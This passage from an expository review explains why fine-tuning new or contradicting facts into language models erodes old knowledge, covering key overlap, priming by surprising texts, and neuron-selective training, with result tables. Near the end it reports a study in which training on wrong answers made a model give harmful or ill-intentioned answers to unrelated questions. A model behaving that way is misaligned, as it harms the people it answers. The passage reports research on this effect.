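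The derivation assumes that no two new facts share an answer and that none shares its answer with the old fact. Questions whose answers are countries violate both assumptions. According to Kaplan and colleagues, repeated answers only make the constant larger, provided the amount of repetition stays fixed. But in their experiments the number of places grows a thousandfold while the list of countries stays the same, so each country is the answer about a thousand times as often, and the square-root growth may not hold. They use the formula only to predict which of two conditions will cause more forgetting.

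### Invented places and random identifiers

To isolate the effect of key overlap, Kaplan and colleagues used new facts that differed only in their subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answer the question "Which country is X located in?" for two kinds of invented places. The first kind had names made by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena gave Bergadena. They discarded any result that matched a real place. The second kind had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country at random, with the countries about equally common.

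They trained on sets of a thousand to a million places. In every run the model learned all the new facts and still answered at least 90 percent of the known training questions correctly. Accuracy on held-out old facts depended heavily on the kind of place. Name-like places lowered it by several points in the smallest sets and by 39 points at a million. Random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any size.

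They also varied the answers, replacing the real countries with invented country names or random labels. With a million facts, the model lost 38 to 41 points when the subjects were name-like places and 4 points when they were identifiers, whichever type of answer was used. The model loses a fact when any other answer becomes more likely than the right one, so a meaningless label can do as much harm as a real country such as Greece.

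The identifiers differ from real names in several ways, such as their fixed prefix and their digits. Kaplan and colleagues therefore added two intermediate conditions, replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens of the kind found in the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the invented places were to those for real cities. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these vectors whether a name belonged to a city. It gave real cities an average probability of 0.91. Then they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

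| New subjects | Average cosine with real cities, last layer | Probe's probability of "city" | Points of held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Forgetting increased with similarity at every level, which is hard to explain by an oddity in the identifiers alone. The cosine is the more reliable of the two measures. It gave the same ordering of the four conditions at every layer after the first few, and in two smaller repeat runs. The probe was unreliable in the middle layers, and only one of the repeat runs reproduced its ordering.

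### Shared wording and shared meaning

Kaplan and colleagues call the name-like subjects "semantic", but they changed the tokens. Bergadena's key may be close to Milan's because the model represents it as a city, or simply because it is made of pieces of city names.

Dang and colleagues tested wording and meaning separately, using whole questions rather than names. They trained a model on reasoning questions about invented people, such as which field a person's degree subject belongs to. For each type of question, they wrote variants that resembled the original in wording, in meaning, in both or in neither. They then measured how much worse the model did on each variant after training on unknown people than after training on known ones.

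| Variant | Share of tokens in common with the original | Drop in performance (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. If the key reflects the whole question and not just the name, as Palit and colleagues assume for their invented biographies, the overlap account would predict this result for keys that depend mostly on tokens. The experiment doesn't settle whether the same holds for names.

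Knowledge editing methods change a single fact by calculating a weight change directly, without ordinary training. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed that each edit also disturbs every other fact in proportion to a normalized overlap between the subjects' keys, which is 1 when an edit affects both subjects equally. For the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, this overlap was above 0.95 in the first layer of all four models they compared. They conclude that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would make Bukovsky a French speaker too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a very high overlap, although different companies make them. Each pair is similar in both wording and subject matter, so these examples also don't show which similarity causes the overlap.

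Most pairs of facts overlapped very little, but a few overlapped a lot. Learning a new fact may therefore mainly damage the few old facts it overlaps with heavily and barely affect the average one. Within a family of models, overlaps generally clustered more closely around zero in the larger models.

### Drift in the model's internal vectors

If learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model knows about Milan, the effect should also be visible inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the internal vector at the last token of each held-out subject's name, halfway through the model's 28 layers. They defined drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a subject's vector before fine-tuning and its vector later, averaged over subjects.

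In runs with 10,000 new facts, drift rose to about 5 percent within the first epoch for both kinds of places, while the model was learning the answer format. It then stayed there with random identifiers but rose to about 11 percent with name-like places. The extra drift accompanied the extra forgetting, although the measurement alone can't show that the drift caused the errors.

The formula for a single store doesn't directly predict this drift because it keeps the keys fixed and changes only W. But in a network with many layers, one layer's output helps form the keys that later layers read, so changing an early layer's store can alter a subject's key in later layers.

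The vectors for old subjects also moved relative to one another, and the cosines between pairs of them changed by about 0.07 on average. Old and new places moved apart, and the average cosine between them fell by about 0.09. Kaplan and colleagues take this to mean that the model separates the new places from the old ones and pushes neighboring old places aside as it does so. If so, overlaps measured before training will overstate the overlaps later in the run.

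In the small network that Palit and colleagues studied, each old fact's internal vector drifted towards the answers of the new facts whose keys overlapped most with its own. Old and new subjects can still move apart, because the output direction of a new fact's answer is different from the vector of its subject.

### Other explanations for the forgetting

A habit of answering without any basis should form equally well with Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, since the model knows neither and learns to answer questions about both. The small losses with identifiers therefore rule out a habit of guessing on every question, but not one of guessing mainly on questions that resemble those the model was rewarded for guessing on. This narrower habit would also spread with similarity, so it could produce the same four graded results. The wrong answers could help distinguish it from interference. If interference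 is the cause, wrong answers about Milan should shift towards the countries of its closest new neighbors, whereas a habit of guessing predicts no such link.

Lack of storage capacity explains these runs less well. A million identifiers require the model to store as many country assignments as a million name-like places do, but they caused a drop of 4 points instead of 39. The model was also probably far from full. Recording one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million assignments take under 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Models trained close to their storage limit may behave differently.

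Dang and colleagues propose a third mechanism, involving attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. As their model learned unknown facts, it attended less to the person's name when producing an answer and relied more on the surrounding words. Its accuracy fell along with its attention to the name. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their earlier values reduced the damage, both on the attribute with the unknown facts and on real-world questions.

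This mechanism may work alongside key overlap. If less of the name reaches the key, the keys for different people in the same question become more alike, and each update spreads further. But forgetting doesn't require any change to the attention weights. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, held-out accuracy ended at 78.2 percent, compared with 78.0 percent when they trained all the weights. Attention patterns can still shift in such a run because the vectors that feed into them change. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also points to the feed-forward layers, since a toy associative memory reproduced the main behavior seen when fine-tuning language models.

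### Which part of the overlap does the damage

In the examples with Milan, an overlap of 0.05 stood for a subject almost unrelated to real cities. The random identifiers are much closer, with an average cosine of 0.45. If raw cosines were the overlaps in the formula, the identifiers should do substantial damage.

For a million identifiers, the sum of squared overlaps S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it would be between about 5,000 and 10,000. The formula therefore predicts much more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Raw cosines rank the four conditions correctly when the number of facts is the same, but even the ranking is wrong when the numbers differ this much.

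Much of the 0.45 probably comes from a direction that all the vectors in a layer share, rather than from anything about cities. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes each internal vector in a transformer as a large shared direction plus a smaller individual part, and reports that two random vectors from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found high average cosines in models that read words, single characters or sound. They also cite earlier work on language models in which subtracting the average vector removed nearly all of this similarity.

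The common part of the overlap may do little lasting damage when the new answers are varied. Through it, every new fact's error affects Milan with the same weight, so the combined effect depends on the sum of the errors. That sum approaches zero once the model's average prediction for the new places matches the actual mix of countries, which the model can learn long before it learns each place's country. After that, only the individual parts of the keys continue to disturb Milan. On this reading, a million identifiers do little harm because their individual parts barely overlap with those of real cities.

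Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. The raw vectors for different facts did not tend to be perpendicular. After whitening, a transformation that shrinks the directions in which many keys point, most pairs were close to perpendicular. Whitened overlaps can't simply replace raw ones in the formula for fine-tuning, because a plain gradient step depends on the raw dot product. Whitening enters Hu and colleagues' formula because the editing methods they analyze calculate each change to protect the stored keys. For now, the cosines can rank sets of new facts of the same size by how much forgetting they will cause, but they can't predict the number of points lost or compare a small set of close neighbors with a large set of distant ones.

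## When learning something new strengthens what was known

The overlap between keys that lets a new fact damage an old one can also let it strengthen the old one, if both facts have the same answer. Keys overlap when their subjects share features, which are directions in a layer's internal vector that represent patterns, such as being the name of an Italian city.

### Four combinations of features and answers

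The single-grid store shows how each combination affects the stored fact that Milan is in Italy. The learning rate and starting probabilities are the same as in the earlier example of invented Greek places. The key overlap with Milan is 0.7 for an invented city and 0.05 for an invented species of beetle.

| New fact | Shares features with Milan | Same answer | Change in Milan's margin over Greece |
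|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena is in Italy | yes | yes | +0.35 |
| Bergadena is in Greece | yes | no | −0.35 |
| The beetle is native to Italy | hardly | yes | +0.025 |
| The beetle is native to Greece | hardly | no | −0.025 |

The answer matters a great deal for Bergadena and hardly at all for the beetle.

Gains of this kind are harder to see than losses. If a model already answers that Milan is in Italy, a wider margin over wrong answers doesn't raise its accuracy and only makes the fact less likely to be lost in later training. Accuracy can rise only on facts that the model gets wrong or answers unreliably. Tests restricted to HighlyKnown facts therefore show losses but miss most of the gains.

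A new fact can also use the old features without supporting or opposing the old answer. If the model learns that Bergadena was founded in 1412, the city features are active, but the answer favors neither Italy nor Greece. In the store, where keys are fixed, this barely changes Milan's margin. In a real network, training also changes the features themselves, so a fact like this can do as much harm as one whose answer favors Greece.

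### Varying shared features and agreement separately

In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) tested these cases in a small linear network. Each input was a list of 80 features, with about 90 percent of them absent. The network represented each feature as a vector in only 20 dimensions, so the vectors had to overlap. It learned five tasks in turn. The tasks shared the feature vectors, but each had its own readouts, the weights that turn the internal vector into an answer.

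The experiments varied how many features the tasks shared and whether those features predicted the same answers, opposite answers or nothing useful. Forgetting was measured as the share of original performance lost on each earlier task, averaged across those tasks.

Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks shared no features, whatever the answers were. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.33 if the tasks were opposed, 0.36 if the new task did not depend on the old features, and 0.21 if the tasks agreed.

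The update rule for this network explains most of the pattern. In one step on the new task, the vector of feature i changes by

−η (Σ γ_j C_ij − β_i) w

Here w is the new readout, γ_j is how strongly it relies on feature j, C_ij is how strongly features i and j occur together in the new data, and β_i is how well feature i predicts the new answer. The sum is over all features j. If feature i never occurs in the new data, C_ij and β_i are both zero and its vector doesn't change. The bracketed term can be large if feature i does occur and predicts the opposite of what it used to.

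An indifferent feature occurs in the new data but has a β_i near zero. Any signal the new readout gets from it is noise, so training reduces it, and keeping the feature distinct from others does not help with the new task. An opposed task still needs the old features, which its separate readout can use with the sign reversed. This may be why opposition did slightly less harm than indifference.

Features that the new data never uses are not fully protected. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, shrinks these features too. When Masip and colleagues added more layers to the network, some forgetting appeared even between tasks with no features in common. A language model has many layers, so facts about unrelated subjects may be less well protected than the one-layer result suggests.

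### Why agreement does not bring forgetting to zero

In the agreeing case, the network still held the old information. A probe, meaning a new readout fitted to the network's internal vectors, recovered the old task with almost no loss. The original readout did worse because the feature vectors had grown by about 44 percent on average. A feature that used to contribute 1 to the answer would now contribute 1.44 through the unchanged readout, and the extra 0.44 would be an error on the old task.

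The vectors grew about as much when the tasks were opposed as when they agreed, but with opposed tasks even the probe lost 0.16. The conflicting updates had changed how the features were arranged relative to one another, so features that had cancelled each other's noise no longer did. When the tasks agreed, that arrangement stayed almost unchanged.

The figure of 0.21 probably overstates the harm that agreeing facts do in a language model. The network had to output exact numbers, whereas the right answer to a factual question only has to score highest. If all the scores grow by the same factor, their order doesn't change.

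The separate readouts may also have contributed to the forgetting. A new readout starts with large errors even on an old task, and these errors change the shared features during training. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that image classifiers forgot less when the new readout was trained alone for a few epochs before the whole network was trained. A language model uses the same output layer for old and new facts, so it has no untrained readout to cause this damage.

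Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, trained simple simulated circuits with a single output to produce one pattern of voltages and then another. As Ibrahim changed the second pattern from the reverse of the first to an exact copy of it, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients rose from −1 to 1, and forgetting fell from its maximum to zero or slightly below. When the patterns were identical, training on the second continued the training on the first, so it could slightly improve performance on the first.

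Masip and colleagues show, however, that when old and new answers share an output layer, training on the new data also lowers the scores of old answers that never occur in it. With the loss normally used for language models, this effect fades once the model gives those answers almost no probability on the new examples.

Language models show gains when the training material agrees with what they already know. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the more known facts a model learned during training, the more accurate it was on other known facts. Replaying a few old facts can also help preserve others. In the small network that Palit and colleagues studied, mixing 16 of 128 old facts into training raised the lowest accuracy reached on the rest from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final accuracy only from 54 to 62 percent. The replayed facts counteracted the shift shared by all old facts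 but did little about the damage specific to each one.

### Is intermediate similarity the most harmful?

Earlier research on image classifiers treated similarity as a single scale and found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues started from two seemingly contradictory results. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned another pair of objects than when it learned a pair of animals. But a network that had first learned two animals and two objects together forgot more about the objects when it next learned a pair of objects.

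They attributed the difference to what the first task had taught the network to distinguish. A network trained only on ships and trucks hasn't learned to represent animals differently from objects, so animals activate much the same features as objects but require different outputs. Training on both animals and objects teaches the network to separate them, so learning more animals interferes less with how it classifies objects.

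To test this, they trained a network on two classes plus a third class of miscellaneous images, which encouraged it to represent unfamiliar images differently. For the second task, they blended the first task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate proportions. They explain this with a theoretical model in which forgetting requires overlapping features, but overlap alone is not enough, since a second task identical to the first only continues the earlier training.

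Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied the similarity of features separately from the similarity of readouts. They trained a small network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, and controlled how similar the two teachers' weights were. When they held one kind of similarity fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other. When the two teachers were identical, the network forgot quickly at first, but it recovered and in the long run forgot less than with any other pair.

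Later work upholds the peak only under certain conditions:

- Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, found it in a similar two-layer network, both with LoRA and when training all the first-layer weights, but only if the network moved on before its units had specialized in particular features of the first task. After specialization, forgetting simply fell as similarity rose.
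- *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports no peak. Forgetting rose steadily as the researchers replaced more of the classes that a later task shared with the first.
- In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a different pattern at each level of task complexity. In some comparisons the most similar tasks caused the most forgetting, and in another similarity made no difference.

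Such varied results would be expected if similarity is really two quantities, feature overlap and agreement. Let s run from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Suppose feature overlap equals s and agreement equals 2s − 1, so agreement runs from −1 to 1. By the gradient rule, the harm is proportional to s(1 − 2s). It is zero for unrelated tasks, peaks at s = 0.25, returns to zero at 0.5 and becomes a benefit above 0.5. If the tasks always share all their features, as in the resistor networks, the harm is proportional to 1 − 2s and falls steadily instead. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same rule can produce a peak or a steady decline, depending on how an experimenter makes tasks more alike.

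In their experiments, Kaplan and colleagues varied only how much the invented places overlapped with real cities. They assigned countries at random, so the places more similar to real cities agreed no better with what the model already knew, and forgetting rose with similarity throughout. If places with Italian-sounding names had usually been in Italy, the rule predicts that the places with the most realistic names would have done less damage, and perhaps strengthened the old knowledge.

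### Unplanned gains in untrained facts

Pletenev and colleagues looked for both gains and losses when they added facts to Llama 3.1 8B through LoRA. They tested each tuned model on 21,036 questions and counted those that moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown or the reverse. The test included the facts they had trained on, so some of the gains may be ordinary learning. Subtracting the number of trained facts from the total gains gives a minimum for the number of untrained facts gained.

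| New facts trained | Unknown to HighlyKnown | Untrained gains, at least | HighlyKnown to Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 111 | 101 | 409 |
| 50 | 241 | 191 | 392 |
| 100 | 185 | 85 | 314 |
| 500, with one known fact added for each | 748 | 248 | 802 |

Losses exceeded gains in every run. The imbalance is even greater in percentages than in raw counts, because the model started with 14,373 Unknown facts and only 2,732 HighlyKnown ones. After training on ten facts, it had lost 15 percent of the HighlyKnown facts and gained less than 1 percent of the Unknown ones.

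Pletenev and colleagues trace the gains to several overlapping causes. Before tuning, the model declined to answer about 15 percent of the questions, and after training on ten or more facts it almost never declined. About a fifth of the gains in the ten-fact run were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Another 27 percent came from answers the tuned model had begun to give far too often. In some runs with ten new facts, it answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times, and an answer repeated that often is sometimes right. These overused answers also accounted for 29 percent of the losses.

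The explanation closest to gradient alignment is that gains occurred among questions of the same kind as the trained facts, such as questions about populated places. These questions made up 35 percent of the gains with ten new facts and 69 percent with a hundred. They also made up 27 and 51 percent of the losses, as one would expect if both help and harm spread through shared features. But the increase from ten facts to a hundred is weak evidence by itself, because the test relations were of only 92 kinds. A hundred random facts cover many more of those kinds than ten do, so more of any changes would involve them by chance.

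Gains were also more likely than losses to end in an answer from the training set. In the run with 50 facts, 40 percent of gains did, compared with 15 percent of losses. Pletenev and colleagues take this as a sign that shared answers help more than they harm. But the trained facts may explain part of the gap, since their answers are in the training set by definition.

Some of the gains look like better answering rather than new knowledge. When asked which region the snack batata vada comes from, the model answered "India" before tuning and "Maharashtra", an Indian state, afterward. It may already have encoded the state, and tuning may have changed only how specific its answer was. The losses include a factual error about the Swiss municipality of Gachnang, which the model correctly placed in the canton of Thurgau before tuning but in Aargau afterward.

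Pletenev and colleagues trained a second model, Mistral 7B, on one new fact together with either paraphrases or known facts. They counted every move between categories, including moves to and from MaybeKnown, and found that 16 to 20 percent of questions improved while 11 to 15 percent got worse. One new fact can't contain the answers to thousands of questions, so most of these gains must come from a change in how the model responds.

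*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers more direct evidence that ways of answering carry over between facts. The researchers first trained some models to answer several forms of request, using either currencies or unrelated capitals with deliberately wrong answers. They then taught all the models new capitals as plain statements. The models with the earlier training were much better at giving the new capitals when asked in those forms, even though they had never seen these facts in a question. Training on wrong answers still helped, so the useful overlap was in the form of the request. The experiment showed earlier training helping with later facts, but fine-tuning on questions could make old facts easier to retrieve in the same way.

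New learning can also extend to other subjects through facts the model already recalls about them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations the models could already recall and replaced the answers with arbitrary animal labels, so that Paris, for example, became "crab". They fine-tuned on some subjects and tested whether the models could give the right animal for others. Across eleven models and 70 relations, success depended strongly on how well a linear readout could recover the original relation from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. This held even after they accounted for how accurately the model recalled the original facts. A model can therefore recall two facts equally well but extend new learning through only one of them.

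## Why surprising and contradicting facts disturb more

A training step changes the model more when the model gave the training text a low probability. In Ren's decomposition of the gradient rule, the prediction error sets the size of the update, and the similarity between the new fact and an old one determines how much the update affects the old one. Two new facts that are equally similar to an old fact can therefore harm it to very different degrees if their prediction errors differ.

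### The first push and the total push

Suppose the model already gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9. A step of plain gradient descent raises that token's score in proportion to the missing 0.1 and lowers the other tokens' scores by the same total amount. If the token starts at 0.001 instead, the increase is proportional to 0.999, about ten times as large. But this factor can never exceed 1, and it is already 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1. One step on an extremely surprising token is therefore barely stronger than one on a moderately surprising token. The loss makes the difference look larger because it has no upper limit. It is 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and 6.9 at 0.001.

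Extremely surprising tokens take more steps to learn. In the single-grid store, any change to a new subject's scores also changes an old subject's scores by that amount times their key overlap. Suppose we teach the model that some place is in Greece and stop when Greece reaches a probability of 0.9. Greece and Italy are the only possible answers, and the place has a key overlap of 0.7 with Milan.

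| Starting probability of Greece | Push in the first step | Total rise of Greece's score relative to Italy's | Loss of margin for Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 16.0 | 11.2 |

If Milan's margin is 5, the model keeps the fact in the first two cases but loses it in the last two. A contradicting fact usually falls near the bottom of the table. If the place is Turin, the model already gives Italy nearly all the probability, and training has to lower that probability far enough for Greece to become the most likely answer.

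### Priming by a single text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far the effects of one text spread. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts. Each contained one of twelve keywords, which were colors, places, jobs or foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "ramen". The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words. For each text, they trained a fresh copy of the original model for 20 to 40 batches, each containing that text and seven examples of ordinary data.

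Then they tested the model on prompts that shared the keyword's theme but had nothing to do with the text. For a text about vermilion, one prompt was the beginning of a sentence about the color of sand. The priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average over prompts of (probability after ÷ probability before)

A score of 1 means no change on average. The memorization score is the same ratio for the keyword in its own text.

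One text claimed that cold air builds up inside hurricanes and that people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion, although it had previously given other answers with high confidence. Priming can therefore displace old knowledge, but the priming score measures only how much more likely the keyword becomes, not whether the right answer is no longer the most likely. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

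Sun and colleagues compared eight properties that they could measure in the texts before training, including length, readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The best predictor of priming was the probability of the keyword in its context. Texts tended to cause priming when that probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts that shared a keyword and a set of prompts, so the rarity of some keywords can't explain it. Rarity was a possible explanation because the priming score is a ratio, so a rare word could score highly after a tiny absolute gain.

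When Sun and colleagues inserted a text into training only once every 20 batches, the pattern was already clear after three presentations. It was much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, which suggests that the pattern depends largely on changes to the weights.

### What prediction error explains about priming

The push in a single step can't explain a threshold near 0.001, because it is already 0.9 when the keyword's probability is 0.1. The total push across steps is a better candidate, because raising a keyword's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 takes about three times as large a change in its score, relative to the other tokens, as raising it from 0.1 to 0.9.

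Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation. Memorizing a surprising text requires a large rise in the keyword's probability, which may also raise it in other contexts. If so, memorization and priming should increase together during training. Over the first five steps, they did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The link also differed significantly in a version of PaLM 2 with the same architecture but further instruction training. Prediction error may therefore explain much of the priming in one model and little in another. Sun and colleagues write that they still don't know the mechanism.

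They also tested whether the low probability causes the priming or merely accompanies it. For each keyword, they took the four texts that had caused the most priming, 48 in all, and had Gemini reword them so that related words led up to the keyword. One text described ripe bananas as vermilion. The new version first described the color as bright red-orange and then called it vermilion, which made the keyword much less surprising. The rewording reduced the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorized the original text.

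Texts chosen for their extreme scores would tend to score lower on any repeat. But ordinary rewording and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming by less, so the keyword's higher probability probably accounts for part of the effect. However, the rewording that made "vermilion" more probable also moved some of the surprise to "red-orange". The priming score measures only "vermilion", so it would not have shown whether the model had started to describe sand as red-orange.

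### Dropping the largest weight changes

The same researchers found a second way to reduce priming almost by accident. After training a model on a text for 20 steps, they undid the largest 8 percent of the weight changes and kept the rest. The priming score fell by a median of 96 percent in PaLM 2, about 70 percent in Gemma and about 50 percent in Llama. Memorization remained largely intact, and PaLM 2 still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

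Earlier work on combining models had suggested keeping the largest changes, since these are often enough to preserve what a model has learned. Sun and colleagues likewise found that keeping only the top 15 percent of changes preserved both memorization and priming. Keeping only the next 15 percent reduced priming, and canceling the top 4 percent had only a mild effect.

The gradient rule partly explains this result, because canceling the largest weight changes removes many of the terms most likely to harm an old fact. By the same reasoning, canceling them should also have weakened the model's memory of the new text, but the model still remembered it. Many small changes may store the new text redundantly, while its spread to other contexts depends on a few large ones. Sun and colleagues do not explain the result, and they tested the method on single texts rather than on thousands of facts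 at once.

### Contradicting facts and unrelated knowledge

Some of the surprising texts in these experiments contradicted what the model knew, and others were only strange. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) directly compares new facts with contradicting ones, which it calls dissonant. It uses CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 short facts, each with a false alternative.

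In one experiment, a model first learned 2,000 facts, which served as its old knowledge, and then 1,000 new ones. In the smallest GPT-2 model, accuracy on the old facts fell only to about 93 percent. In a third stage, the model learned answers that contradicted the 1,000 newer facts. Accuracy on the 2,000 old facts then fell to 18 percent, even though none of the contradictions concerned them. The contrast between new and contradicting facts also appeared in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion).

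Clemente and colleagues then tried to protect the old facts by training only selected neurons, the individual units within each layer. They added up each neuron's gradients over the earlier training and called neurons with small totals "plastic" and those with large totals "stubborn". For new facts, training only plastic neurons kept accuracy on the old facts above 98 percent, but this did not solve the problem with contradictions. The table gives the percentage of old facts the smallest model still answered correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of contradictions it learned.

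| Neurons trained | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 (100) | 24 (100) | 18 (99) |
| 8,000 with the largest gradients on the new text | 60 (99) | 54 (97) | 20 (100) |
| 8,000 plastic | 91 (2) | 43 (6) | 22 (28) |
| 20,000 plastic | 74 (75) | 32 (59) | 8 (100) |

With 8,000 plastic neurons and ten contradictions, the model kept most of its old knowledge but learned almost nothing. With 20,000 plastic neurons, it learned all 1,000 contradictions but kept fewer old facts than when every neuron was trainable. A small total gradient means that small changes to a neuron had little effect on the loss during earlier training. The old facts may still not withstand the large changes needed to overturn an answer.

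ROME, a knowledge editing method, did no better with many contradictions. The edited model kept 89 percent of the old facts after ten contradictions but only 15 percent after 1,000, and it never learned more than 30 percent of the contradictions.

When all neurons were trainable, ten contradictions did more harm than 1,000, which is hard to explain if each contradiction simply adds damage. The gradients from ten answers may cancel each other less than those from a thousand varied ones, or repeated training on such a small set may be harmful whatever it contains. Clemente and colleagues used the sets of 10 and 100 only for contradictions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of a tiny training set.

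### Contradiction or more training?

Clemente and colleagues conclude that contradictions indiscriminately destroy unrelated knowledge, but some of the extra damage may come from longer training. When they trained all the weights until the model had learned the new material, contradicting facts took twice as many epochs as new ones, which gave the weights more opportunity to move. The longer training fits the larger total push that a contradiction requires. They also introduced the contradictions in the third stage of training and the new facts in the second. A closer control would have added another 1,000 new facts in the third stage and trained for as many steps as the contradictions took.

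Some of their other runs are evidence against this explanation. When they used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of facts, the model learned the contradictions poorly but still lost about as many old facts. GPT-2 XL also lost old knowledge when they trained too few neurons for it to learn the contradictions. Extra epochs are therefore not necessary for the damage. However, the same number of steps can change the weights by different amounts, because the prediction errors on new facts shrink as the model learns them, while those on unlearned contradictions stay large and keep changing the weights.

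Kaplan and colleagues tested more directly whether distance in weights causes forgetting. They trained a model on 10,000 invented places with realistic names and added a penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and those of an earlier copy. Held-out accuracy still fell by about 10 points, much as it did without the penalty. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting only by making the model learn fewer new facts. This makes sense in the store, where the harm depends on which answers' scores a change affects, but a penalty on distance treats all directions alike. The test used only new facts, so it doesn't rule out distance as a cause of the damage from contradictions.

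The old facts may also have been related to the contradictions. They concerned other subjects, but they came from the same dataset, which repeats a limited set of relations, such as a person's mother tongue or religion. Kaplan and colleagues found much less damage when the new subjects' keys were less similar to those of real places, and Dang and colleagues found that shared wording spreads damage between questions. Training on the contradictions could therefore have damaged the old facts because their sentences were similar. To show that the damage is indiscriminate, an experiment would need old facts that differ from the contradictions in wording and relation as well as in subject.

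A recent experiment on a much larger model found little loss of general knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained separate models on each level. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, these models were about as accurate as one trained on correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly after training on some of the trivia sets, but the size of the drop did not track how wrong the answers were.

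The old answers had not disappeared either. The models gave wrong answers in free text, but when choosing between options they still gave the true answer more probability. Their behavior, however, did change broadly. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, about 4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, which roughly means harmful or ill-intentioned. After training on the worst errors, over 60 percent were.

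The results may differ because of the size of the models, the amount of training or the test itself. In a multiple-choice exam, a model can still recognize an answer that it no longer produces on its own, and Clemente and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answers. The new result shows at least that contradictions need not destroy most of a model's knowledge.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that a contradiction usually causes less misalignment when the training text gives it a coherent context. They replaced the outcomes of twelve recent events with false ones and generated two versions of the training text for each. For one version, the writer was told simply to assert the false outcome. The other described a coherent world in which it was true, and this version caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve events. A classifier trained on the models' internal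 vectors showed that most models given the coherent version had come to represent the false outcome as more truthful than the real one. As with the rewording of surprising texts, adding context reduced the side effects of learning the same claim.

### When the model is confident and the text disagrees

A model may give an answer a low probability because it has no idea which answer is right or because it is sure of a different one. Entropy distinguishes these cases:

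H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is each token's probability. If 200 countries are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.005 and H is 5.3. If one country has a probability of 0.995 and another has 0.005, H is 0.03.

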